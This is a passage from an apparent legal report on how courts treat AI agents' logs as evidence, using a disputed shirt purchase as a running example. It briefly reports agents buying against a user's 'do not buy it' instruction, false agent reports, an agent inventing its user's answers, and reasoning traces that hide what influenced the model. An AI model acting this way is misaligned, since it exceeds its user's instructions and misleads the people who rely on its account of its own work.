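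Under Rule 901(b)(9), a party can also authenticate the output of a process or system by describing the system and showing that it "produces an accurate result". For most of an agent's log, the relevant system is the part of the harness that records events. The provider could explain how the harness saves each message and tool call, and show that the saved entries match what the model and the tools sent. This would not show that the model's sentences were true.

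Since December 2017, a party has been able to prove these points with a written certificate instead of a live witness. Rule 902(13) covers records that an electronic system generates. Rule 902(14) covers data copied from a device or file, which a party normally verifies with a hash. A hash is a short code that software calculates from a file's contents, and if the hashes of the original and the copy match, the copy is almost certainly exact. The party must give the other side notice and a chance to inspect the record and the certificate.

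A matching hash shows only that the file hasn't changed since someone calculated the first hash. If the harness had already dropped a message, or an employee had already edited the file, the hashes would still match. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), the group of judges and lawyers that drafts changes to these rules, also points out that a 902(13) certificate doesn't stop the opponent from objecting that the information is unreliable.

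A company's certificate may not prove who typed a message either. In *United States v. Browne* (2016), prosecutors offered Facebook chats with a certificate from the company. A federal appeals court held that the certificate wasn't enough, because Facebook could confirm which accounts had exchanged messages and when, but not who had written them. The court relied on other evidence, including testimony from people who had chatted with the defendant, to link him to the messages. The same problem would arise if the shirt buyer said that a relative had used the account, or that an entry labelled "user" had come from a shop's web page.

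A user might also accuse the provider of altering the log. The committee has a working draft of a new Rule 901(c) for evidence, including text, that someone may have fabricated with generative AI. Under the draft, the user would first have to present enough evidence to support a finding of fabrication. The provider would then have to persuade the judge that the log was more likely than not authentic, and a knowledgeable employee's testimony would not ordinarily be enough.

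*Proof Is Becoming a Subscription* (Brinsa, 2026) describes warning signs that the committee's reporter, Daniel Capra, has suggested adding to the draft's explanatory note. They include inconsistent timestamps, missing metadata and gaps in the record of who held the file, all of which could matter for an agent's log. Changing a line of text is much easier than faking a video, but the draft wouldn't apply if an employee deleted "do not buy it" by hand. The ordinary low standard would still apply to that accusation.

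### The user's own words

Under Rule 801(d)(2), a user's message is not hearsay when the provider offers it against the user. The provider in the Lisbon case could offer "OK, finalize the hotel" as the user's own statement. The rule also covers statements that a party adopted. If the agent wrote "I'll assume you want the cheapest room" and the user answered "fine", the provider could offer both messages. If the user didn't answer, the provider would have to show that the user saw the message and would naturally have objected if it was wrong.

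This rule works only against the person who made the statement, so the shirt buyer can't use it to introduce "do not buy it". But the buyer doesn't need it, because courts generally don't treat commands as hearsay. A command isn't an assertion that could be true or false, and the words matter here because the buyer gave the agent that instruction.

A message such as "I'm only comparing prices today" is an assertion, but Rule 803(3) makes a hearsay exception for statements about what a person intends or plans at the time. The exception dates back at least to *Mutual Life Insurance Co. v. Hillmon* (1892), in which the Supreme Court held that a jury could consider a man's letters about a journey he intended to make as evidence both that he intended to go and that he went.

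Rule 803(3) doesn't admit a statement of memory to prove the event remembered. If the buyer writes the morning after the purchase, "I told it not to buy anything", the message describes a past instruction, and the exception doesn't cover it. The buyer could still testify about the instruction and face questions from the provider's lawyer. Messages sent before the purchase are therefore more likely to fit the exception.

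Under Rule 106, if one party introduces part of a statement, the other can require the rest if leaving it out would be unfair. Since a 2023 amendment, this has applied even if the hearsay rule would otherwise exclude the missing part. So if the provider quoted one line from a conversation with a hotel customer, the customer could insist that the jury also see "Let me see the total before you charge my card".

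### Can a machine make a statement?

Rule 801 defines a statement as an assertion by a person, so American courts have generally concluded that output a machine produces by itself can't be hearsay.

In *United States v. Lizarraga-Tirado* (2015), the defendant said that border agents had arrested him on the Mexican side of the border. The prosecution offered a Google Earth image with a marker at the coordinates that an agent had recorded during the arrest. A federal appeals court reasoned that the marker was not hearsay because the program had placed it automatically, so no person had asserted anything. A marker that a person had placed and labelled by hand would have been hearsay. The court treated possible errors by the program as a matter for authentication. In *United States v. Washington* (2007), another appeals court had applied similar reasoning to printouts from machines that tested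 a driver's blood.

A person's words stored on a computer, such as an email, are still that person's statement, not machine output. An agent's log contains both human and machine entries, and whether a court admits one depends partly on who wrote it and why a party offers it.

| Entry in the shirt log | What a party might want to prove with it | Likely treatment under the present hearsay rule |
|---|---|---|
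| The agent's call to the shop's checkout tool | That the agent tried to place an order | Not hearsay, because the call is an action |
| The shop's automatic order confirmation | That the order went through | Probably not hearsay, because a program produced it |
| "Only 2 left", typed by a shop employee | That stock really was low | Hearsay, unless an exception applies |
| The same words | That the agent had read a stock warning | Not hearsay, because their truth doesn't matter |
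| The agent's report, "You approved this purchase" | That the user approved | Arguably not hearsay, because no person wrote it |

The last entry shows that the present rule can fit a language model badly. If an employee of the provider had written "The customer approved this purchase", the provider would need a hearsay exception to use the sentence as proof of approval. The provider can argue that it doesn't need an exception when a model writes the same sentence.

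Although a reasoning trace meets the usual test for machine output, since no person composed it, it reads like testimony because it contains claims about what the user said and explanations of why the agent acted. A human witness who made those claims in court would have to take an oath and answer questions, but nobody can cross-examine a trace.

Testing, the usual remedy for machine errors, doesn't help much with an agent's logged reasoning. Engineers can test a positioning device by taking it to places whose coordinates they know, and they can test whether a harness stores text correctly. But they have no comparable way to confirm that "I ordered it because stock was low" gives the true cause of an order. The hint tests show that such explanations often leave out what influenced the model.

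In *People v. Wakefield* (2019), a New York appeals court held that the source code of a DNA-analysis program was not a declarant, the legal term for the person who makes a statement. The court left open the possibility that an AI system could be one in another case.

Many of the best uses of a trace don't depend on whether its contents are true. If the buyer offers the calculation with the mistaken $40 limit only to show which number the agent was using, the calculation would not be hearsay even if a person had written it. The same goes for "the user told me not to buy", offered to show that the model still had the instruction. The question is harder when a party asks the court to believe the agent's account of what the user wanted or why the agent acted.

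A judge can also exclude the log under Rule 403 if the danger of misleading the jury or causing unfair prejudice substantially outweighs its value as evidence. The judge might do so if the log contains a fluent explanation that nobody can test, especially if the user's original messages are available.

Reasoning summaries face another obstacle. Rule 1002 normally requires a party to produce the original of a document to prove its contents. If the provider offers the summary "Booking the cheapest hotel as requested" to prove what the full trace contained, the user could object that the summary is not the original. Rule 1004 allows substitutes if, for example, the original was lost without bad faith or cannot be obtained by court order, so whether the summary is admitted may depend on whether the original is available.

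### Is the log a business record?

Rule 803(6) admits routine business records even though they are hearsay. A provider may not need this exception for text that a model wrote, as long as courts treat that text as machine output rather than hearsay. It does need this exception, or another one, for assertions by people.

Someone with knowledge of the event must have made the record, or supplied the information in it, at or near the time of the event. The timing is easy to show, because a harness saves most entries within seconds. Knowledge is harder to show, because the rule assumes that a person observed the event, and no person watched the agent decide to order the shirt.

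The user knows what they wanted, but courts usually admit a business record only if the person who supplied the information was acting in the course of the business. This limit goes back to *Johnson v. Lutz* (1930), in which New York's highest court excluded a police report based on what bystanders had told the officer. Although the police had a duty to write reports, the bystanders had no duty to inform them. Similarly, the court in *Browne* did not accept the chats as Facebook's business records, because Facebook neither verifies nor relies on what its users write to each other. An agent's provider has a somewhat stronger argument that its logs are business records, because it relies on user messages to carry out tasks, but it usually can't check whether those messages are true.

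The company must also have kept the record in the course of a regular activity, and must make such records as a regular practice. A harness that logs every run should satisfy both conditions. A file that employees put together after the complaint would not. The result is less clear if the provider normally deletes traces after 30 days but keeps the ones that support its position, because that selection isn't routine even if the logging is.

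A custodian or another qualified witness has to establish these conditions, in person or by certificate. The witness must understand how the company makes and keeps its records, but doesn't have to understand how the model reached its decision. For many agents, the application's developer holds the tool calls and a separate company holds the raw trace, so one certificate may not cover the whole log.

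Even if the provider meets all these conditions, the user can keep the record out of evidence by showing that its source, or the method or circumstances of its preparation, makes it untrustworthy. To challenge an agent's report, the user could cite Fayyazi and colleagues' findings on false reports, or Transluce's example of an agent that invented its user's answers. A judge might reply that studies of other models don't prove much about this one. A contradiction inside the log would be more persuasive. If the report refers to the user's approval but the reply field is empty, the log itself is direct evidence that the report is wrong.

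### Records made for disputes

The Supreme Court limited the use of business records as evidence in *Palmer v. Hoffman* (1943). In December 1940, a train was in a fatal accident at a road crossing in Massachusetts. Two days later, a railroad official and a representative of the state's utilities commission interviewed the train's engineer, who signed a statement. The engineer died before the trial, and the railroad offered the statement as a record made in the regular course of its business.

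The Court rejected the statement because its "primary utility is in litigating, not in railroading". It contrasted such statements with payrolls, bills of lading and other records a company needs for its daily work. Collecting a statement after every accident wouldn't make those statements routine in the necessary sense. The Court was interpreting an earlier statute, but judges still use the case when applying Rule 803(6).

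An ordinary agent log is closer to a payroll record than to the engineer's statement. The harness needs the conversation and tool outputs to continue the task, and software engineers use the log to find faults. The harness writes most entries before anyone has complained. If the provider later asks the agent, "Why did you buy the shirt?", and files the answer, that record is much more like the railroad's interview.

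Logs that companies design with disputes in mind fall between these examples. Suppose a provider that keeps losing chargebacks adds a field called "user consent confirmed", which the model fills in automatically before each purchase. Because the entries are automatic and made at the time of the events, they have a stronger case for admission. But if no other part of the system uses the field, and employees open it only to answer complaints, its main purpose is to win disputes. The official note to a 2014 amendment makes it easier to object to such a record, because an opponent can argue, without introducing evidence on the point, that it was prepared in anticipation of litigation and favours the party that made it.

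The provider would have a better argument if the payment software could not proceed until it received the user's confirmation, because the record would then control whether a purchase happened. The record would also be better evidence, since a false entry would cause problems before any lawsuit.

A legal duty to keep records may also help get a log admitted. In *Lewis v. Baker* (1975), a federal appeals court allowed a railroad's accident reports into evidence even though the company could expect lawsuits over accidents. Regulators required the reports, the railroad used them in its own work, and the employees who prepared them had not been involved in the accident. If Congress passed the AI AGENT Act, a provider could make a similar argument about the real-time records the bill would require. The comparison would be weaker for the reasoning trace, because the model that wrote it also placed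 the order.

### What became of proposed Rule 707

Federal rulemakers have tried to treat AI output as a problem of expert evidence. Under Rule 702, a party that calls an expert must show that the testimony will help the jury, rests on sufficient facts, and comes from reliable methods that the expert applied reliably. But if an employee prints an AI system's conclusion and brings it to court, no expert testifies, and Rule 702 doesn't clearly apply.

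In August 2025, the judiciary published a proposed Rule 707 to close this gap. It would have applied Rule 702's requirements to "machine-generated evidence" offered without an expert, if the same conclusion from a human would count as expert testimony. It exempted the output of simple scientific instruments.

The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules held two hearings in January 2026 and received more than 70 written comments. Most commenters thought the term "machine-generated" was too broad. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a public-interest law firm, pointed out that, read literally, it could cover any computer printout. Some commenters thought the rule was premature, while others, including the American Civil Liberties Union, said that parties were already presenting AI evidence without experts, especially in criminal cases. Others wanted advance notice, and commenters disagreed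 about whether to require an expert.

Critics also feared that the rule would encourage parties to offer AI output without an expert. Andrea Roth, a law professor at Berkeley, replied that "the status quo already allows this", according to Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes*. Roth suggested limiting the rule to "computer-generated conclusions", so it would not cover most ordinary printouts.

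On 7 May 2026, the committee decided not to send the rule forward. It had prepared a narrower draft that refers to artificial intelligence instead of machines, ordinarily requires an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the evidence, and requires notice. Under the draft's explanatory note, judges would consider what records the system keeps, what it deletes, and whether anyone can reproduce or audit the output. If nobody can explain the process, the judge should usually exclude the result, although an expert could overcome this with studies showing a low error rate. The committee chose to consult technology specialists before deciding whether to publish this version or whether the courts need a rule.

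Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that any version was more than three years from taking effect. In August, the Committee on Rules of Practice and Procedure's *Request for Comments on Proposed Amendments to the Federal Rules and Forms* (2026) invited comments on other evidence rules but omitted Rule 707. In September, the committee, which supervises the evidence committee, reported that Rule 707 was still under consideration.

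The evidence committee met again in Boston on 15 October. Brinsa reports that the meeting opened with a panel on deepfakes, with academics and specialists from OpenAI and Meta. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the AI project because of concerns about the burden on lawyers, the pace of technology and the definition of AI. Rule 707 is still a draft, so courts must apply the existing rules.

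The rule might not have covered the shirt agent's reasoning anyway. "The user said no, but stock is low" resembles an ordinary witness's account of what the witness knew and decided, which a court wouldn't normally require an expert to give. Rule 707 would fit better if the provider asked a second model to interpret "finalize the hotel" and offered its answer as proof of what the phrase meant. The provider would then have to show that the second model interprets such requests reliably, which would be difficult because changes in wording can greatly affect its answers.

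### Should AI statements count as hearsay?

*Evidence Law's AI Problem and the Hearsay Solution*, a forthcoming *Harvard Law Review* article by Vanderbilt law professor Jeffrey Bellin, proposes expanding the definition of hearsay to include statements by AI. Courts would then use the existing hearsay framework to decide which statements to admit. According to the article's abstract, posted in Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (2026), no current rule squarely prevents a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT identified the defendant as the culprit. The officer could not normally repeat the same accusation from another person, because it would be hearsay.

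The evidence committee thinks the hearsay rule is probably the wrong tool because cross-examination is the remedy for hearsay, and nobody can cross-examine an AI process. This argument isn't conclusive, because the impossibility of cross-examination can also be a reason to keep a statement out. In *Palmer v. Hoffman*, the Court excluded an engineer's statement even though he had died and couldn't be questioned.

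Under Bellin's proposal, the shirt log's sentence "You approved this purchase" would be hearsay if the provider offered it to prove that the buyer had approved, and the provider would have to find an exception. The buyer might have an easier time using the agent's words against the provider. Courts already treat an employee's statements about their work as the employer's own when the other side offers them, and they could extend that rule to a company's AI agent.

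Some hearsay exceptions fit a language model poorly because they depend on assumptions about people. Rule 803(3), for instance, relies partly on the idea that people usually know what they intend when they speak. Researchers dispute whether a model's written reasons match what produces its actions. So even if a logged sentence such as "I'll order now because stock is low" fits the rule's wording, a judge would have to decide whether the rule's justification applies to the model.

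Philosophers also ask when a report counts as evidence for its content. Šekrst (2026), in *Who Put the I in AI?*, sets two conditions for a machine's statements about itself. The reference condition requires the statement to be about the machine that produced it, and the causation condition requires it to be suitably connected to the state it reports. Someone's remark that it is raining is evidence of rain only if the rain is part of the reason for the remark.

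Šekrst asked two families of small models whether they were conscious. Their answers depended heavily on how the question was framed, and Šekrst traced the standard denial to a small set of example conversations used late in training. Because training had produced the denials, they were no better as evidence than trained claims of consciousness. Šekrst uses "admissible" in a philosophical rather than legal sense. The models also had at most 1.4 billion parameters, so the experiments can't show whether a modern shopping agent describes its reasoning accurately.

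The conditions are still useful for questioning a sentence in a log. Suppose the shirt agent writes, "I checked with the user before ordering." If the agent is continuing from a summary of someone else's session, "I" may refer to events this agent took no part in. If its provider trained it to end every report by assuring the reader that it had permission, it may write the sentence even when it didn't ask.

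### England's presumption and the Post Office cases

English law shows the danger of trusting computer records too easily. Section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 required prosecutors who relied on a computer record to show that the computer had been working properly. Parliament repealed the requirement in 1999, after the Law Commission, which advises the government on legal reform, found it impractical. Courts then relied on a common-law presumption that a computer was working properly unless there was evidence to the contrary.

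During the same period, the Post Office was introducing Horizon, an accounting system supplied by Fujitsu. Horizon showed shortfalls at many branches, and the Post Office demanded the money from the subpostmasters who ran them. Courts convicted more than 900 people in cases connected with Horizon, most of which the Post Office prosecuted itself.

The civil case against Lee Castleton, a subpostmaster in Bridlington, is closer to a dispute over an agent. Castleton said Horizon had caused the shortfalls in his accounts, but he had no lawyer at the trial and no independent way to inspect the system. In 2007, the High Court found that Horizon had been working properly and held him liable for about £26,000. He also had to pay legal costs of about £321,000, which bankrupted him.

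In December 2019, after a group of subpostmasters sued, the High Court found that bugs in Horizon could cause false shortfalls and had done so. It also found that Fujitsu employees could change branch accounts remotely without the subpostmaster's knowledge. The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in April 2021, and Parliament overturned hundreds more by statute in 2024.

Both the presumption and the Post Office's failure to disclose problems it knew about contributed to these injustices. The failure to disclose was central to the Court of Appeal's decision. It also made the presumption harder to displace, because subpostmasters needed evidence of a fault, and the Post Office and Fujitsu held that evidence.

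American law requires slightly more of the party offering a computer record, which must produce some evidence about the system. But a routine certificate can be enough, and under the business-records rule the opponent must show that the record is untrustworthy. A user who sees only an agent's final report may be in much the same position as Castleton, because the provider holds the full log, the records of earlier faults and the model itself.

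The presumption is also hard to apply to a language model. A harness works properly if it saves each message unchanged, but it is less clear what working properly means for a model that writes "the user wants me to order this". The model may operate exactly as its developer built it to and still be wrong about the user. A court that presumed the whole system reliable could mistake an accurate record of that sentence for proof of what the user wanted.

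From January to April 2025, the Ministry of Justice ran a call for evidence on reforming the presumption in criminal cases. The presumption still applied at the time. The ministry wanted to separate evidence generated by software from ordinary digital material such as text messages and photographs, so that prosecutors wouldn't have to prove the reliability of every phone. An agent's log contains both kinds, because the user's messages are ordinary communications but software generates the trace and the agent's report.

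A dispute between a user and a provider would normally be a civil case, which that consultation didn't cover. In such cases, the Civil Evidence Act 1995 allows hearsay and leaves the judge to decide how much weight it deserves. The Act lists factors for judges to consider, including whether the original statement dates from the time of the events, whether anyone involved had a motive to misrepresent the facts, and whether the statement was an edited account or made for a particular purpose. Parliament wrote that list for human statements, but a judge could apply it to a reasoning summary or a consent field that a provider had added to win chargebacks.

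## Who can obtain the log, and what may be missing?

A court can weigh a log only if someone has kept it and the party who needs it can get it. When a user accuses a provider of carelessness, the provider usually holds the best evidence about its own conduct. It also decides how long to keep that evidence and knows what it has deleted.

The agent's developer and the company that provides the model may also each hold only part of the log. If a user sues the developer, the developer may never have received the reasoning trace.

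### What providers keep, and for how long

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google publish retention rules for consumer chats. The table gives the main ones as they stood in 2025.

| Service | How long chats normally stay | After the user deletes a chat or turns history off | Longer storage |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Until the user deletes them | Up to 30 days | Chats needed for security or legal reasons |
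| Claude | Until the user deletes them | Up to 30 days | Up to five years, without identifying details, if the user allows training |
| Gemini | 18 months by default | Up to 72 hours with history off | Up to three years for chats that human reviewers have seen |

Companies revise these rules often, so a party to a dispute needs the version that applied on the day of the purchase. A company can also set separate rules for its agent. When OpenAI launched Operator in January 2025, it said it might keep deleted chats and screenshots for up to 90 days. Developers who used OpenAI's models through its programming interface had a default limit of 30 days for most logs, and some could arrange for OpenAI to store nothing.

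A provider that deletes logs after 30 days might delete one before the user's deadline to dispute a charge. Regulation Z gives a credit-card holder 60 days after the issuer sends the statement to report a billing error.

Even a surviving log may contain only a summary or an encrypted copy of the reasoning. The encrypted copy could be important because a developer may have stored it with the rest of the run even if the provider kept nothing. But only the provider can decrypt it, so a court might have to get the file from the developer and the key from the provider.

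ChatGPT and Claude let users download their chat history. A download made soon after the purchase is good evidence of what the user said, and it protects the user if the provider later loses the conversation. But it's a poor substitute for the harness's log, because it probably won't include a raw trace that the provider never showed the user, or the shortened text that the model worked from after compaction.

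### How a user can ask for the rest

In the EU, Article 15 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lets a user request a copy of their personal data without suing anyone, and the company normally has a month to reply. In *Nowak* (2017), the EU's Court of Justice held that an examiner's comments on a candidate's exam paper were the candidate's personal data. A user could argue that the same rule applies to a sentence like "the user wants the cheapest room" in a trace, since it is also a comment about an identifiable person. The provider could reply that handing over the trace would expose trade secrets, which the regulation allows it to protect.

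In the United States, a user who wants more than the provider offers will often have to sue and use discovery, the process by which each side obtains evidence from the other. Federal courts allow discovery of material that is relevant and proportionate to the case. A dispute over the price of a shirt justifies very little expense, but the provider can probably find one user's log cheaply, and the user has no other way to get it. Small-claims courts and arbitrators usually allow much less discovery than federal courts.

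A shop or bank that wants the conversation would do better to ask the user for it than to ask the company that runs the agent. A federal privacy law prevents some communications companies from giving message contents to private litigants without the user's consent, and it's unclear whether that law covers chats with an AI agent.

### Why requests for AI evidence fail

In *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof*, Cen, Ismael and Zheng (2026) examined how companies and public bodies resist such requests. They started with a casebook, news reports and cases they already knew, then followed citations and searched legal databases. They analysed 13 cases or groups of cases, recording what each side asked for, what it received and which of ten recurring issues came up.

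Cen and colleagues found two main kinds of objection to disclosing evidence. The party holding the evidence argues that the other side hasn't shown why it needs the material, or that trade secrets, privacy or cost prevent disclosure. Together, these objections can block a request, because the party asking can't show why the evidence matters without first seeing some of it. They call this the "privatization of proof".

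In 24 criminal cases, defendants asked for the source code of TrueAllele, a program that analyses mixed DNA samples. Courts refused to order disclosure in 21. In the three where defendants succeeded, the defence could point to errors that independent reviewers had found in comparable software. A user who wants an agent's trace may similarly have a better chance with evidence that the same agent has ignored other users' instructions.

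In *Mobley v. Workday*, a job applicant alleges that Workday's screening software discriminated against him and others. The plaintiffs asked for data on how applicants had fared, which was stored on Workday's servers. Workday said the data belonged to the employers that used its software, and the employers sent the plaintiffs back to Workday. An agent's developer and its model provider could likewise each send a user to the other.

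A Canadian case, *Mehrara v. Canada* (2024), concerned records of what a decision-maker had seen. Immigration officers used a tool called Chinook to view applicants' details in a spreadsheet, and the department deleted the spreadsheets every day. The court accepted that Chinook only organised information from another database, so the department didn't have to produce the spreadsheets, but it remarked that daily deletion might not be best practice. For an AI agent, the equivalent record is the text that the harness sent to the model at each step. If the harness discards that text, it may be impossible to check whether compaction removed an instruction.

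The study can't show how often courts refuse access in general, because the researchers didn't choose their cases at random. Most of the cases concerned jobs, public benefits, criminal evidence or copyright. Some requests for access succeeded. In *K.W. v. Armstrong*, a court ordered Idaho to disclose how a program set disabled people's care budgets. The disclosure showed that the state had never tested the program for accuracy or bias.

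Cen and colleagues propose a three-step test for judges. A judge would first ask whether the party needs more access to prove its claim, and whether access equal to the other side's would be enough. The judge would then compare the benefit and risk of the request with those of a baseline, which is the least access needed to reproduce the basis of the claim. The request passes if

$$\frac{\text{benefit of requested access}}{\text{risk of requested access}} \geq \frac{\text{benefit of baseline access}}{\text{risk of baseline access}}.$$

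Finally, the party holding the evidence could offer a substitute, such as supervised testing, if it serves the same purpose.

Suppose the shirt buyer claims only that the provider broke a promise to ask before buying. The buyer already has the promise, the instruction and the charge, so the request for the trace would probably fail at the first step. If the buyer claims instead that the provider was careless, the trace could help show what went wrong, and the request would get past that step. The baseline might be a chance to rerun the agent on the same task.

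The second step is harder to apply. Cen and colleagues measure benefit by how much the party would have to spend to recreate the access it wants. That works for a model that someone could retrain at great cost, but no amount of money would recreate the trace of a particular run.

### Twenty million ChatGPT conversations

Chat logs can be difficult to get, even for a large newspaper with experienced lawyers. The New York Times sued Microsoft and OpenAI in December 2023, alleging that the companies had copied its articles to train their models and that ChatGPT sometimes reproduced them. Logs of users' conversations could show how often ChatGPT did this, but according to Cen and colleagues, the plaintiffs learned only in November 2024 that OpenAI had not been preserving the logs.

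On 13 May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve all output logs that it would otherwise delete. According to the law firm Duane Morris, the order included chats that users had asked to delete and data that privacy laws gave them a right to erase. OpenAI argued in its formal objection, *The New York Times Company v. Microsoft Corporation et al* (2025), that the order threatened the privacy of hundreds of millions of people. District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order in June. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025) reports that Stein thought it a "permissible inference" that some users would delete chats because they had used ChatGPT to infringe copyright.

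The continuing duty ended on 26 September 2025, under an agreement the court approved in October. OpenAI still had to keep the logs it had already set aside and go on preserving logs associated with web domains the publishers identified.

The parties also argued about how many logs OpenAI should hand over. The publishers wanted 120 million conversations from December 2022 to November 2024, but accepted OpenAI's proposal of 20 million as a first step. OpenAI then objected to producing the whole sample, arguing that more than 99.99% of the chats had nothing to do with the publishers' claims (OpenAI, 2025). In November 2025, Wang ordered OpenAI to produce the whole sample, and in December refused to reconsider.

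Wang considered three safeguards sufficient, according to Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026): the sample was a tiny share of the tens of billions of logs, OpenAI would remove identifying details, and a protective order limited how the parties could use the material. Stein affirmed the orders on 5 January 2026, according to MLex's *OpenAI must produce 20m anonymized ChatGPT conversations to news outlets* (2026).

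The version that OpenAI produced in mid-December contained more than 19 billion redactions made by an AI tool, according to a motion for sanctions filed in July 2026 by the News Plaintiffs (2026), the Times and its fellow publishers. They quote Wang as saying there were over a thousand redactions per log and calling the data "unusable". OpenAI supplied a less heavily redacted version in January, about a week before the deadline for gathering facts. In March, Wang ordered it to produce another 88 million logs, as reported in Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026).

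In the motion, the publishers also allege that OpenAI deleted billions of conversations after the lawsuit began and made tens of billions more unsearchable by compressing them. They allege that it destroyed almost all the logs from its developer interface and replaced more than a million conversations in the agreed sample because it had deleted the originals. These are allegations, not court findings. OpenAI replied in August that the publishers were trying to "rewrite history" (MLex, 2026, *OpenAI says news outlets' sanctions motion seeks to 'rewrite history'*). In early November, the parties were still waiting for a ruling on the main copyright claims (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*).

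The shirt buyer would be asking for a single log, their own, so other people's privacy would be a much weaker objection. But a provider might still say that an archived log is too expensive to retrieve. Heavy redaction could also remove the prices, names and addresses in dispute. If the provider does delete nearly all its developer logs, its servers would hold no conversations from many agents built by other companies.

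The case gives little guidance on reasoning traces. The sample ends in November 2024, two months after OpenAI released its first model trained to reason at length, and the dispute has been about what ChatGPT told its users.

### Are a user's chats privileged?

Attorney-client privilege lets people keep confidential discussions with their lawyers out of evidence. In *United States v. Heppner* (2026), prosecutors wanted to use documents that a financial executive had produced with Claude after he learned that he was a target of a fraud investigation. He had later sent the documents to his lawyers. *Your AI Prompts Aren't 'Thinking.'* (Cox and Dabdoub, 2026) reports that Judge Jed Rakoff rejected his claim of privilege, partly because users accept under Anthropic's privacy policy that what they enter isn't confidential.

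Rakoff also rejected protection under the work-product doctrine, which covers material prepared for litigation. Prosecutors had argued that this protection generally requires a lawyer's involvement, and the defendant had used Claude on his own. The ruling doesn't bind other courts. A user in a civil case might have a better argument, because the federal civil rule covers documents that either a party or a lawyer prepares.

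An instruction to buy a shirt isn't a request for legal advice, so privilege wouldn't cover it. Messages the user types after the purchase are riskier. Someone who asks a chatbot "I told it to order the shirt, but can I still get my money back?" may create the most damaging evidence in the case.

Companies can lose protection too. In *Concord Music Group v. Anthropic* (2025), a federal court treated prompts from an investigation of an AI system as work product, but required a party that planned to use the results through a witness to disclose all the investigation's prompts and outputs, including unsuccessful attempts. If a provider reran the shirt agent a hundred times to show that it normally obeys instructions, the same reasoning could allow the user to demand every run, including any in which the agent disobeyed.

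### When the log is gone

In American federal courts, Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure governs lost electronic evidence. It applies only if a party should have kept the information for a lawsuit, lost it by failing to take reasonable steps, and can't restore or replace it. The duty to keep information normally begins when a party can reasonably expect litigation. A provider that deletes a log on day 30 under its usual schedule has probably done nothing wrong if the user first complains on day 40. But if the user had complained and threatened to sue on day 20, the provider should have stopped the deletion.

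If one party's loss of logs harmed the other side, the judge can order measures no greater than necessary to repair the harm, such as letting the parties tell the jury about the deletion. Only if the party that lost the logs meant to deprive the other side of the evidence can the judge presume that the logs were unfavourable to that party, tell the jury to presume it, or decide the whole case against that party. In the OpenAI case, the publishers want the judge to bar OpenAI from relying on the 20 million logs and to tell the jury that it deleted billions of others.

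The rule affects the layers of an agent's log differently. If the provider loses the conversation but the user has downloaded a copy, that copy replaces the lost evidence and the rule doesn't apply, whereas nothing can replace a lost raw trace. The rule also binds users, so someone who threatens to sue and then deletes a message saying "yes, buy it" could face the same sanctions.

A presumption against the provider would still be limited to what the missing record could have shown. It might support a finding that the agent had registered the ban on buying, but hardly a finding about what the user privately wanted.

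The EU's new Product Liability Directive relies less on the defendant's intent. It covers software, including AI systems, that companies put on the market or into service after 9 December 2026. A person claiming compensation can ask the court to order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence at its disposal, if they present enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible. The court must limit the order to what is necessary and proportionate, and protect trade secrets. If the defendant fails to comply, the court presumes that the product was defective unless the defendant proves otherwise.

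A deleted log may no longer be "at the defendant's disposal", so a provider might avoid this presumption by keeping few records. Another rule could help the user by requiring the court to presume a defect, a causal link or both. It applies if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult despite any disclosure, and the user shows that the defect or link is likely.

The directive wouldn't help the shirt buyer, because it doesn't cover purely financial losses. It covers injury, damage to property, and the destruction or corruption of data that isn't used for professional purposes. Someone could therefore have a claim if an agent deleted their family photographs, but probably not if it booked the wrong hotel.

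### Laws that require logs

Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The records must help people identify risks, monitor the system after its release and oversee its operation. Article 19 requires providers to keep the logs they control for a period suited to the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise. Article 26 places a similar duty on organisations that use these systems.

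An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed the duties to 2 December 2027 for systems in listed areas such as recruitment, credit scoring and education, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices and machinery.

An ordinary shopping agent is unlikely to count as high-risk, so these articles wouldn't require anyone to keep the shirt log. They probably would cover an agent that ranks job applicants. Even for that agent, the Act requires a record of events but doesn't mention the model's reasoning trace. A system could comply by recording its inputs, actions and outputs, without recording how it interpreted an instruction.

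Once the duties apply, they could also affect liability. Under the Product Liability Directive, a court presumes a defect if a product breaks mandatory safety requirements meant to prevent the kind of damage that occurred. The directive's preamble gives the example of a product without the logging equipment that the law requires.

The American AI AGENT Act would come closer to covering the shirt case, because it includes a general duty to keep real-time records of agents' actions. Senator Mark Warner released a draft on 29 June 2026 and introduced the bill, S. 5051, on 21 July, according to Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), a law firm. The bill concerns "custodial user agents", which the draft defined as software that a user has expressly authorised to deal with a large online platform, according to DLA Piper (2026), another law firm. An agent that buys only from a small independent shop might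 therefore fall outside that definition.

As Luitel explains in Fortune, the bill would also direct the National Institute of Standards and Technology to identify or develop standards for proving that a user delegated authority and for keeping auditable records. Because the duty concerns actions, it wouldn't necessarily preserve the reasoning trace. The bill will lapse unless Congress passes it before the current session ends in early January 2027.

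### Keeping evidence without keeping everything

Long retention helps honest users and providers prove what happened, but it also creates a large store of private information. An agent's log can reveal more than an ordinary chat, because the agent may open emails, bank pages and medical bookings to finish its task. The log may also contain information about people who never agreed to use the agent, such as those who have written to the user. Hackers could steal these records, and litigants in unrelated cases could demand them. For example, the people whose chats were in the ChatGPT sample had no part in the copyright dispute.

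European law is meant to limit both kinds of harm. The GDPR requires companies not to keep personal data longer than they need it and lets people demand erasure in many circumstances. A company can refuse to erase data that it needs for a legal claim. Under Article 18, if the company no longer needs the data but the user needs it for a claim, the user can require the company to store it without otherwise using it. A user who disputes a purchase could invoke this right at once, before the provider's normal deletion date.

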